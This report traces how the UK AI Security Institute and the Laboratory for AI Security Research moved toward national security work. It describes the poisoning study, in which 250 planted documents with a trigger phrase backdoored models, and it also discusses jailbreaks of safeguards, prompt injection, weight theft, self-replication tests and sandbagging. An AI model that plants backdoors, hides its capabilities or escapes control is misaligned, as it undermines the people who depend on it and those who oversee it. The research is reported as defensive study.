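# The UK AI Security Institute's shift toward national security work

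## The institute before 2025 and the security bodies around it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its current name in February 2025. According to its website, it has over 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It cannot license, fine or ban anything. Since its launch it has drawn closer to the country's cyber, defence and intelligence agencies, but the purpose of these ties is unclear. They could help protect the public from people who misuse AI, or protect AI companies from foreign governments that want to steal or sabotage their work, and the institute could do one of these jobs well while doing little of the other.

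### Models, weights and two kinds of security

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro among its examples. Companies that build frontier models are called frontier developers.

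Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. The others keep them on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut customers off. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without any of these controls.

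A foreign state could want to steal a copy of a model because it would get, for the cost of an intelligence operation, something that was very expensive to train. It could run the model in private, with no company logging what its hackers or weapons scientists ask, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. It could also search the copy for weaknesses in the original, which its adversaries' ministries and companies may by then be using. Someone who can tamper with the weights or the training data can try to plant behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, and the developer would then distribute the altered model. An employee with the right permissions may be able to carry out either the theft or the tampering without a sophisticated hack.

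Security *from* AI means protecting the public and the state against harm that people do with AI systems, or that the systems do themselves. Security *of* AI means protecting the systems and their developers against theft, tampering and spying. Testing what a chatbot can explain about pathogens and strengthening its refusals help against a terrorist who tries to learn from it. Those measures don't stop a spy in the data centre, so a developer also needs staff vetting, tight access controls and network monitoring. Security from AI depends partly on security of AI, because the safeguards that protect the public are largely worthless once someone has stolen the model's weights.

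The government drew a similar line at the start, in different terms. The definitions at the end of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) limit "AI security" to protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. They put harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, under "AI safety". Under these definitions, a chemical weapon made with a chatbot's help was a safety problem. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* still used "AI security" in that narrow sense two years later. In the institute's present name, "security" covers much of what the founding paper called safety.

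### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. It had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ian Hogarth, who led it, was an investor who had co-written an annual report on the progress of AI since 2018, and he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

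When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its team had more than 50 years' combined experience. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years and listed 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

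National security officials advised the taskforce from its first months. Three of the seven people on its initial advisory board came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Hogarth said they were included because several of the risks touched national security. The other members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems follow human intentions. The whole board later moved to the institute, which therefore had ties to the intelligence agencies before 2025.

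In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the institute on 26 October. It would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Sunak argued that companies should not judge their own work, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He said legislation could wait because nobody could write sensible laws for something that was not yet fully understood.

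The institute launched a week later, on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its annual funding would stay at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. Its first evaluations would cover models' help to malicious actors, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does.

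Security of AI was a small part of that plan. The department listed "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" among the properties to evaluate, and named insecure weights as one route to misuse. In its only sentence on national security, it said the institute would draw on defence and security experts to assess the risks of advanced AI capabilities. The plan did not task the institute with helping companies keep out foreign intelligence services.

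### What the first tests covered

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, which listed misuse first. Within misuse, it had chosen to focus on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber attack because the possible harm was so large. The other headings were societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The adequacy of developers' own cybersecurity, which the founding paper had included, was not a heading.

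The first results came from work done in time for the Bletchley summit. The security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a network. Its experts scored language models against expert performance on each task and concluded that current models might help a novice with a limited number of them. This evidence was thin because it rested on the experts' judgement, with no comparison group of novices working unaided. In biology, the institute's own researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and saw accuracy rise steeply, from about 5% to 60%. The questions measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

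Safeguards did worst. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could immediately break a model's safeguards with basic prompts and get help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More elaborate methods took a couple of hours.

The same publication included a study of bias. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, in the role of a friend, to recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. Sunak had therefore fairly described the early work as ranging from social harms to extreme risks. That work included cyber and biological misuse well before the institute's name included "security".

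### How testing before release works

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model, and the institute's staff try to find out what the model can be made to do. They described their methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* about a year after the launch.

The least laborious method is to give the model a bank of questions and have a second model mark its answers against a rubric written by specialists. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a target computer system and find a hidden string. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing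 tools such as a search engine. Of these methods, it most closely tests whether the model makes an attacker more capable, which is what a government wants to know.

There is seldom time for all of this before a release, so the institute set out three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- If they turn up a worrying jump in capability, staff spend another one to two weeks probing by hand and devising new attacks.
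- The most serious cases go to full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards. It also raised the possibility that a reassuring result in the first tier might be false, in which case the deeper tests would never start.

Evaluators can report only the capabilities they managed to draw out of a model. A determined attacker with more time, better software around the model or a way to retrain it may get further. For this reason the institute does not certify any model as safe. It gives its findings to the developer, who may repair a weak safeguard and who alone decides whether to release the model. A state evaluator has an advantage over a private one because it can build secret knowledge about weapons and hostile groups into its tests.

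### Access by consent

All of this depends on the developer agreeing to hand over the model. Before the summit, the leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but the founding paper said only that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. At Bletchley, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined ten countries and the European Union in a statement on testing before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a "shared objective" and a "shared ambition", with no deadlines or penalties. It also gives governments a role in ensuring outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries", which for most of these companies means the United States. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* described the agreement as "currently voluntary" and reported that Sunak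 expected binding requirements would probably follow.

In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the continued lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that the AI Security Institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that its way of working had been "under threat", in a year when its access was interrupted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

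Ministers have sent mixed signals. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone. This is a serious point, because a foreign company can decline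 to serve a small market, but in making it Reynolds also admitted how little leverage Britain has.

### The departments and agencies

DSIT, set up in February 2023, ran science and technology policy and housed the institute for its first two and a half years. On 22 July 2026, the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's GOV.UK page confirms the move, though parts of the institute's own website still name DSIT. The institute is not part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is the old business department with science and innovation added and whose name appears in official documents from late 2026.

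Two of the bodies around the institute deal mainly with dangers to the public and the armed forces. The Home Office is responsible for policing, borders and counter-terrorism, and the Home Secretary answers to Parliament for MI5, the domestic security service. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence, including on defence against chemical and biological weapons.

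GCHQ intercepts and analyses foreign communications and helps defend British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public-facing arm, publishes guidance, warns organisations of attacks and helps them through serious incidents. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of MI5, advises businesses and universities on guarding buildings, vetting staff and protecting research from foreign spies. An AI developer in Britain worried about the security of its model weights would turn to the NCSC about its network and to the NPSA about its staff. Neither can order a company to follow its advice.

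## November 2024: the Laboratory for AI Security Research

A year after the institute opened, the government set up a second body with a similar name, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden announced it on 25 November 2024 at a NATO cyber defence conference in London. He was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office post, in the Labour government elected that July. LASR is a partnership of government bodies, universities and a company. Most of its work is on the security of AI, which had been a small part of the institute's founding plan. It has no connection with LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme in London.

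### The threats McFadden named

Most of the speech was about Russia. In *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*, McFadden told the conference that Russian attackers had hit Ukraine's power grid, airports and mobile networks, and had widened their targets to include members of the alliance. He also named China, North Korea and Iran. His only concrete example of AI in an attack was North Korea, which the United States had publicly accused the year before of trying to use AI to speed up its malware development and scan for weaknesses. He argued that the allies had to "stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race".

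These threats all involve hostile actors using AI. McFadden did not mention anyone stealing a model or tampering with one, although defending AI systems against attack is most of what LASR does. Plexal, the innovation company that handles LASR's dealings with industry, defines AI security as defending models and the systems around them against adversaries who might steal data, disrupt operations or damage assets. LASR's official mission is wider and covers risks both "to and from AI".

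Some specialists thought the speech exaggerated Russia's cyber capabilities. McFadden had said that Russia could "turn off the lights for millions of people" with a cyber attack. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at RUSI, called this "not grounded in reality", according to The Record's *UK minister criticized over 'hyperbolic' speech on Russia's cyber capabilities*. Telecoms.com's *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) described the official announcement as vague about the threats and said the AI Safety Institute already seemed to cover much of the same ground as LASR.

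### Money and partners

The government provided £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which finances national security work across government. The taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million. Officials described the funding model as "catalytic". Security Matters reported that this means the state pays for the first round and invites companies to add money and collaborate. The announcements included no target for company contributions, which were voluntary.

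McFadden placed the laboratory "at the University of Oxford", but it is really a programme spread across several organisations. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, listed ten partners. Four of them are outside government, and their jobs are fairly clear from Plexal's *LASR work commences*:

- The University of Oxford trains researchers, starting with ten doctoral students across five science departments. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) studies AI supply chains and how well countries are prepared.
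- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, researches weaknesses in models, ways to detect interference with them, and safeguards against misuse.
- Queen's University Belfast runs a hub where companies and academics work on AI and cyber security together. Its researchers were already trying to make AI malware detectors harder to fool.
- Plexal recruits companies, runs programmes for small firms and hosts a shared workspace in Stratford, east London.

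The other six partners are GCHQ, the NCSC, DSIT, the Foreign Office, Dstl and the institute, and their individual roles are much harder to identify. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* has a single entry for all of government, which it describes as working with commercial partners to turn research into "dual-use" tools, meaning tools with both civil and military uses. GCHQ and the NCSC are the most visible, through a later project with the technology company Cisco. The Foreign Office issued the launch announcement jointly with the Cabinet Office and answered questions about LASR in Parliament. The Foreign Secretary is the minister responsible for GCHQ, which helps explain the department's involvement. Dstl is listed as a partner but has no task in any of LASR's published programmes.

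The institute was a contributing partner and did not lead the work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* did not list it as a partner, though this may mean little, because the list included DSIT, which the institute was then part of. In the clearest official description of the relationship, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament in January 2025 that the institute was collaborating with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cybersecurity and AI security interact, "coordinating where there are shared objectives" (Vallance (2025), *Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The institute's website lists LASR, the NCSC and Dstl among its government partners with expertise in AI and cyber risks.

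As the Telecoms.com writer noticed, the institute's work overlaps with LASR's, but only in part. Both work on safeguards and on attacks against large language models. The institute mostly tests what malicious users could do with the most capable models, while LASR also deals with the ordinary AI systems that banks, factories and ministries run.

LASR was also to work with foreign allies, starting, Markson reported, with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Turing's part in LASR includes research with academics in "close allied nations", but the programmes on LASR's website include no named joint project with a Five Eyes government. The agencies may still share unpublished work.

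### What the researchers set out to study

An MP asked whether LASR would be ready in time to inform the government's defence review. Doughty replied for the Foreign Office, in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024), that it had "only just started its work". Some of the groundwork dated from August 2024, when the Alan Turing Institute invited universities to bid for AI security projects as part of a multi-year programme with government agencies. Its call for proposals, *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), does not mention LASR, but the topics closely match the job the institute took on in LASR three months later. The call is the most detailed public guide to the questions the agencies wanted answered.

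Several of those questions are directly relevant to the threat from hostile states. Can a model's owner tell from its behaviour alone that an attacker has subtly altered its weights? Can a buyer who does not trust a model's supplier work out its "family tree", or check its maker's claims about the training data? Can someone with only the weights reconstruct private training data? The Turing also wanted work on small, compressed models in phones and industrial sensors, where encryption may be impractical, and on the capability thresholds that should count as a "red line" in tests of frontier models.

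The Turing gave lower priority to AI-enabled hacking, the danger McFadden would stress in November. It wrote that technical research on the subject would not be the main focus of the first year, because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive.

Projects could receive £50,000 to £200,000 and had to finish by the end of March 2025. The work was unclassified, but researchers might have to pass security screening, and they needed the programme's approval to publish. The Turing promised not to withhold approval unreasonably. If LASR's projects run on similar terms, that may be one reason so few results are public.

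### The poisoning study

The most substantial public result from LASR's partners came in October 2025, from researchers at the institute, the Turing, the AI company Anthropic and two universities. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious documents into the text a model learns from. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it.

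Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That is an impractical amount of text for a large model, so bigger models seemed safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally the rest of the time.

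One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The researchers then tried a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to respond. They trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

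A hostile state could write 250 web pages for almost nothing, but the study does not show that it could sabotage a frontier model. The largest model tested was small by frontier standards, and the backdoor in the main experiment produced only nonsense. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in the early training data survive the safety training that developers do before release.

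It is unclear whether this study counts as LASR's work, because the researchers acknowledge support from "His Majesty's Government" without naming LASR. But the Turing's 2024 call had asked for almost the same evidence, on how much data an attacker would need to control to poison future models. The AI Security Institute said it released the findings to raise awareness and encourage others to protect their models.

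### What LASR has published under its own name

The clearest example is a taxonomy of the AI supply chain, which Oxford's centre and Plexal drew up from workshops with organisations adopting AI. According to GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, it sets out the components of an AI system, their security risks and the points where they can fail. It is meant to give buyers, suppliers and officials a common vocabulary. The taxonomy doesn't secure a system by itself, but it is useful because a company has to know what its components are before it can check where they came from.

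Researchers presented other projects around a conference in Oxford in autumn 2025. The programme in GCSCC's *AI Security Research Showcases* includes Cagatay Yucel of Oxford on "AI Kill Planes", a new way of modelling threats to AI, and Ihsen Alouani of Queen's University Belfast on recent attacks against the alignment of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It lists titles and speakers but no methods or findings.

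Little else is public. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* names three research areas (supply chains, agents and infrastructure) but lists no papers under them. In May 2026, eighteen months after the launch, LASR's home page still had "Lorem ipsum" filler text where descriptions of doctoral places should have been. By the middle of the year, its online community for companies and researchers had closed. A neglected website is weak evidence about the research, some of which may be in government hands, but outsiders cannot judge what the £8.22 million paid for.

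### Programmes for companies

LASR's work with small British firms is much better documented. The first programme, LASR Validate, ran for six weeks in early 2025 and let six firms test product ideas with possible customers in finance, telecoms, defence and national security. According to Plexal's *LASR Validate begins*, one of the firms, eCora, makes a secure container that lets software run on an untrusted machine without the machine's owner seeing inside. Fendr makes tools meant to stop staff from leaking sensitive data into chatbots. Syncrosis offers to detect poisoned queries and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model. Some of the other firms' work had less to do with the security of AI. Pytilia, for example, was working on a way to reduce the false alarms that AI systems give to human analysts.

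Cisco became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. McFadden called the collaboration "a trailblazer where others can follow". In *Strengthening AI Security*, Cisco promises expertise and work with universities and small firms but does not specify a financial contribution. LASR says the partnership, which includes GCHQ and the NCSC, will run research and demonstration projects from the north-west of England.

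Cisco and the government then supported a ten-week programme on AI agents, from late August to the end of October 2025. LASR (2025) asked firms for ways to stop impostor agents from joining a network, keep agents from retrieving data they should not see, and protect the platforms on which agents run. A call on supply chains followed in December. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* lists the three firms chosen as Mind Foundry, which makes AI for defence; Secure Agentics, which monitors agents and intervenes when they misbehave; and Tikos Technologies, which traces activity inside a model to look for vulnerabilities. LASR advertised further opportunities in all three research areas during 2026, with the last deadline in July.

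Cisco and the government sponsored the supply chain programme, so some funding evidently continued. The announcements don't include the amount, and the only sum in them for LASR as a whole is the original £8.22 million. It is therefore hard to tell whether the catalytic model has worked. It brought in one large company in the first six months, but there is no published figure for outside investment to compare with the government's.

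### Who benefits

Small British security firms benefit most directly, because LASR's programmes offer them funding, mentoring and introductions to customers. Organisations that use AI, including government departments, the armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure, benefit less directly. For example, a ministry that buys a model from abroad needs to know whether someone has planted a backdoor in it, which is one of the main problems LASR studies.

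Frontier developers get much less from LASR. None was among the founding partners, and the company programmes are for small firms. The supply chain work aims to protect customers from flaws in models that developers trained, so developers are part of the problem it addresses. Some of the research could still help them. The poisoning study, in which Anthropic took part, gives developers a reason to screen their training data more closely. Methods for detecting altered weights would be useful to any company worried about tampering by an insider. LASR's infrastructure research, on secure computing, networks and access controls, is the most relevant to preventing the theft of weights, but LASR has not published a tool or a result for that purpose.

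Universities are a target too. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports the Turing's warning that hostile states want British AI research for its sensitive datasets and for models they could use maliciously. Thieves could also study stolen tools for countering misuse to learn how to evade them. LASR's researchers produce this kind of work, which is a reasonable argument for some of the lab's secrecy.

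### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

In 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute, which does much of LASR's research, to make national defence its focus. The Turing had worked on defence since it was founded in 2015, alongside health and the environment. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, and its chair, Douglas Gurr, agreed to "step up" work on defence and security. Staff were already angry about job cuts and cancelled projects, and on 4 September Innes announced her resignation. Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, but Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that the Turing would probably keep taking direction from the government.

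DSIT insisted that the Turing was independent, but said ministers could fairly expect "some kind of input" because it relied so heavily on public funds. In practice, a body that depends on one funder has little room to refuse it, even if it is legally independent. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected to making defence nearly the Turing's only purpose, though not to defence work itself. He thought the government was using the change as cover for wider failures at the institute, and he wanted a national body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. The Turing's management replied that environment and health work would continue where it served the priorities of government and private funders.

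LASR's work at the Turing was probably safer than the institute's other research during this period, because it belongs to the defence and national security programme that Kyle wanted to expand. Six Turing researchers co-wrote the poisoning study, which came out a month after Innes resigned, and Plexal still named the Turing as a partner in 2026. LASR's broader research may have fared worse. The 2024 call included research on whether security measures make AI systems less fair, and on how people and organisations use these systems in practice. According to Times Higher Education, the Turing's leaders allegedly told staff after the resignation that digital society and policy did not interest ministers.

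## The February 2025 renaming and what it changed on paper

Kyle had already moved the AI Safety Institute in a similar direction. On 14 February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that it was now the AI Security Institute. Administratively, little changed. The GOV.UK page *AI Safety Institute* lists the old body as closed that day because of a change of name. The institute stayed inside DSIT and gained no legal powers. It is harder to tell whether its work changed, because Kyle and his department described the change differently in four texts over ten days.

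### The week of the announcement

Three days before the Munich speech, Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Sixty countries signed it, including France, China and India. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. That July, a minister answering a peer's question about Paris gave the same reasons almost word for word (Twycross, 2025).

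The US Vice President, JD Vance, had told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". On 13 February, Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that Britain would soon drop "safety" from the institute's name. Kyle responded with a statement calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". The government had begun the year with an AI Opportunities Action Plan meant to raise economic growth. On the day of the renaming, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

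### Four descriptions of one change

DSIT published its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on the day of the speech. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament headed "AI Security Institute". The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

The press release, the statement and the letter list almost the same subjects for the institute: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added how AI could undermine human control. The documents' wording varies more on other points.

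| | Had the work changed? | Bias and freedom of speech | Danger from AI itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK government press release, 14 February | It "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The institute "will not focus on" them | No mention |
| Kyle's Munich speech, 14 February | The new name matches "what most people would expect" | The scientists "are not" working on them | Losing control "would be catastrophic" |
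| AI Security Institute statement, 24 February | These are "the priorities they have always focussed on" | The work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Kyle's letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The name "better reflects the Institute's focus" | The institute "will not focus on" them | Risks may come from the models, as in the statement |

The press release is the least consistent of the four. In it, Kyle promises that the work "won't change", but the release also uses words such as "revitalised", "recast" and "reset". According to its opening line, national security and protection from crime become "founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today", but ten days later Kyle told Parliament that national security would "continue to be a driving principle".

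The version for Parliament is closer to the record. Intelligence officials had advised the institute's predecessor since 2023. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced test results in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, had good grounds to say in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The two versions may differ in tone only because they had different audiences, since a press release is meant to announce something new and a minister writing to a select committee has reasons to stress continuity.

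### New commitments and existing ones

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. It was to work with the Home Office, and one of its jobs was to find ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. The 2023 plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included cybercrime among the capabilities to test, but not fraud or abuse images.

The team may have barely existed in February. Kyle said in Munich that he was launching it "today". On 24 February he told Parliament that the institute "will" launch it, but told Onwurah that he had launched it. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, an undated post from after the renaming, still includes an advertisement for someone to lead the work.

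The institute had a new research agenda by early May, when the trade body techUK (2025) discussed it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one of the team's tests in some detail. Staff and other government bodies wrote requests for technical help with crime. Some were plainly criminal, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded and repeated the requests to build a large dataset and put it to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

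This test measures how willing a model is to help a fraudster, not whether it offers more help than a search engine would. The institute planned further studies to compare models with search engines. It also acknowledged that the test covered only text and single exchanges, which leaves out cloned voices, fake video and the long conversations that many scams depend on. Child sexual abuse images were prominent in the press release, but in the agenda they were still only an "emerging area we are exploring".

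It is harder to tell whether the partnership with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, was new. In Munich, Kyle said the institute "will collaborate" with Dstl to assess what frontier models can do in dual-use science. Ten days later, the letter to Onwurah said the two bodies already "collaborate closely" on this work. They had been in contact before February, because Markson named both as LASR partners in November 2024. The February texts may have announced a new joint project or publicised an existing one. Outsiders have little chance of finding out which, because the institute left its work on dual-use science out of its published agenda.

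The promise to work with LASR, the NCSC and the "national security community" was mostly an existing commitment. The institute had been a LASR partner from the beginning and was already working with the NCSC. Hogarth described these ties as "deepening", which is plausible, but none of the four texts gives a budget, staffing figure or deadline to check this against.

Kyle also said in his speech, though the press release left it out, that he had instructed the institute to play "a leading role" in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The institute could already test open models under its 2023 plan, but the emphasis on country of origin was new. Kyle said American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but Britain needed to examine everyone's models. He did not say whose he had in mind. Earlier in the speech he had cited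 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly AI could advance. The government would share the results with allies but not with the public.

In February, Kyle did not mention the government's existing plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, had reported that intention in *Our First Year* in November 2024, calling it "a critical step" towards the power and independence the institute needed. When an MP asked whether the institute might get regulatory powers, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for DSIT on 31 March that ministers were still refining their proposals for AI legislation and would consult on them "in due course". A law would probably have mattered more than a new name, because the institute depends on companies' consent.

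### Bias and the promise that nothing would change

Journalists noticed the contradiction at once. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" with his department's position on bias, which critics outside government were already attacking. Both can be true only if the institute had already stopped working on bias, or had done so little that stopping made no practical difference.

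The institute had done some work on bias before the renaming. Its 2023 founding plan listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the things to evaluate, and it published a study of biased career advice in February 2024. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung still counted "the impacts on society" among the five areas its tests covered. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had also invited grant applications on AI systems that might reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. But bias was never its main focus, and the headline tests of May 2024 did not include it. Kyle was therefore accurate when he told Parliament on 24 February that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias. The same day, he told Onwurah that it "will not focus on" bias, which was a decision about future work and removed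 a subject the founding plan had named.

The 2023 plan covered disinformation and effects on democracy but did not list freedom of speech as a subject for evaluation, so the institute had no programme on it to close.

On 24 February Kyle also addressed who would now look at bias, a question he had left open in Munich. He pointed to two other parts of DSIT's work, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance. The Challenge funded ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, while AI assurance covers checks that organisations can use to show their systems are trustworthy. Neither was a replacement for a government team testing frontier models. In another answer on 1 July, Clark told Parliament that the Challenge had "recently concluded" after paying out just over £465,000 across four sectors.

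The institute kept researching AI's effects on society, although some early coverage suggested it had stopped. Two of the six risk areas in its research agenda are social, but none of the six is about bias or discrimination. "Human influence" covers manipulation by AI and the emotional attachments people form with chatbots. "Societal resilience", which the institute called a new activity for 2025, includes overreliance on AI, job disruption and the danger of building AI into critical infrastructure.

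### Risks from the models themselves

A reader who saw only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the institute had also stopped working on loss of control. Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok".

Kyle's speech contradicted this. He told the Munich audience that scientists at the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs". In the written statement and the letter, he cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from models as well as from people misusing them. He told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with it.

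After the renaming, the institute's research agenda still had a section on autonomous systems, even though the new name suggests a focus on human enemies. The section includes a set of 50 tasks for measuring whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The institute also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test and so hides what it can do.

### Hostile states as users of AI

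All four texts use "security" almost entirely to mean security from AI. Kyle's speech refers to states most clearly, describing "state-sponsored hackers" who use AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in computer systems. In the press release, he promised protection from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". None of the texts mentions model weights, espionage against AI companies or the recruitment of their employees. They describe AI companies as partners in testing and economic growth, never as targets.

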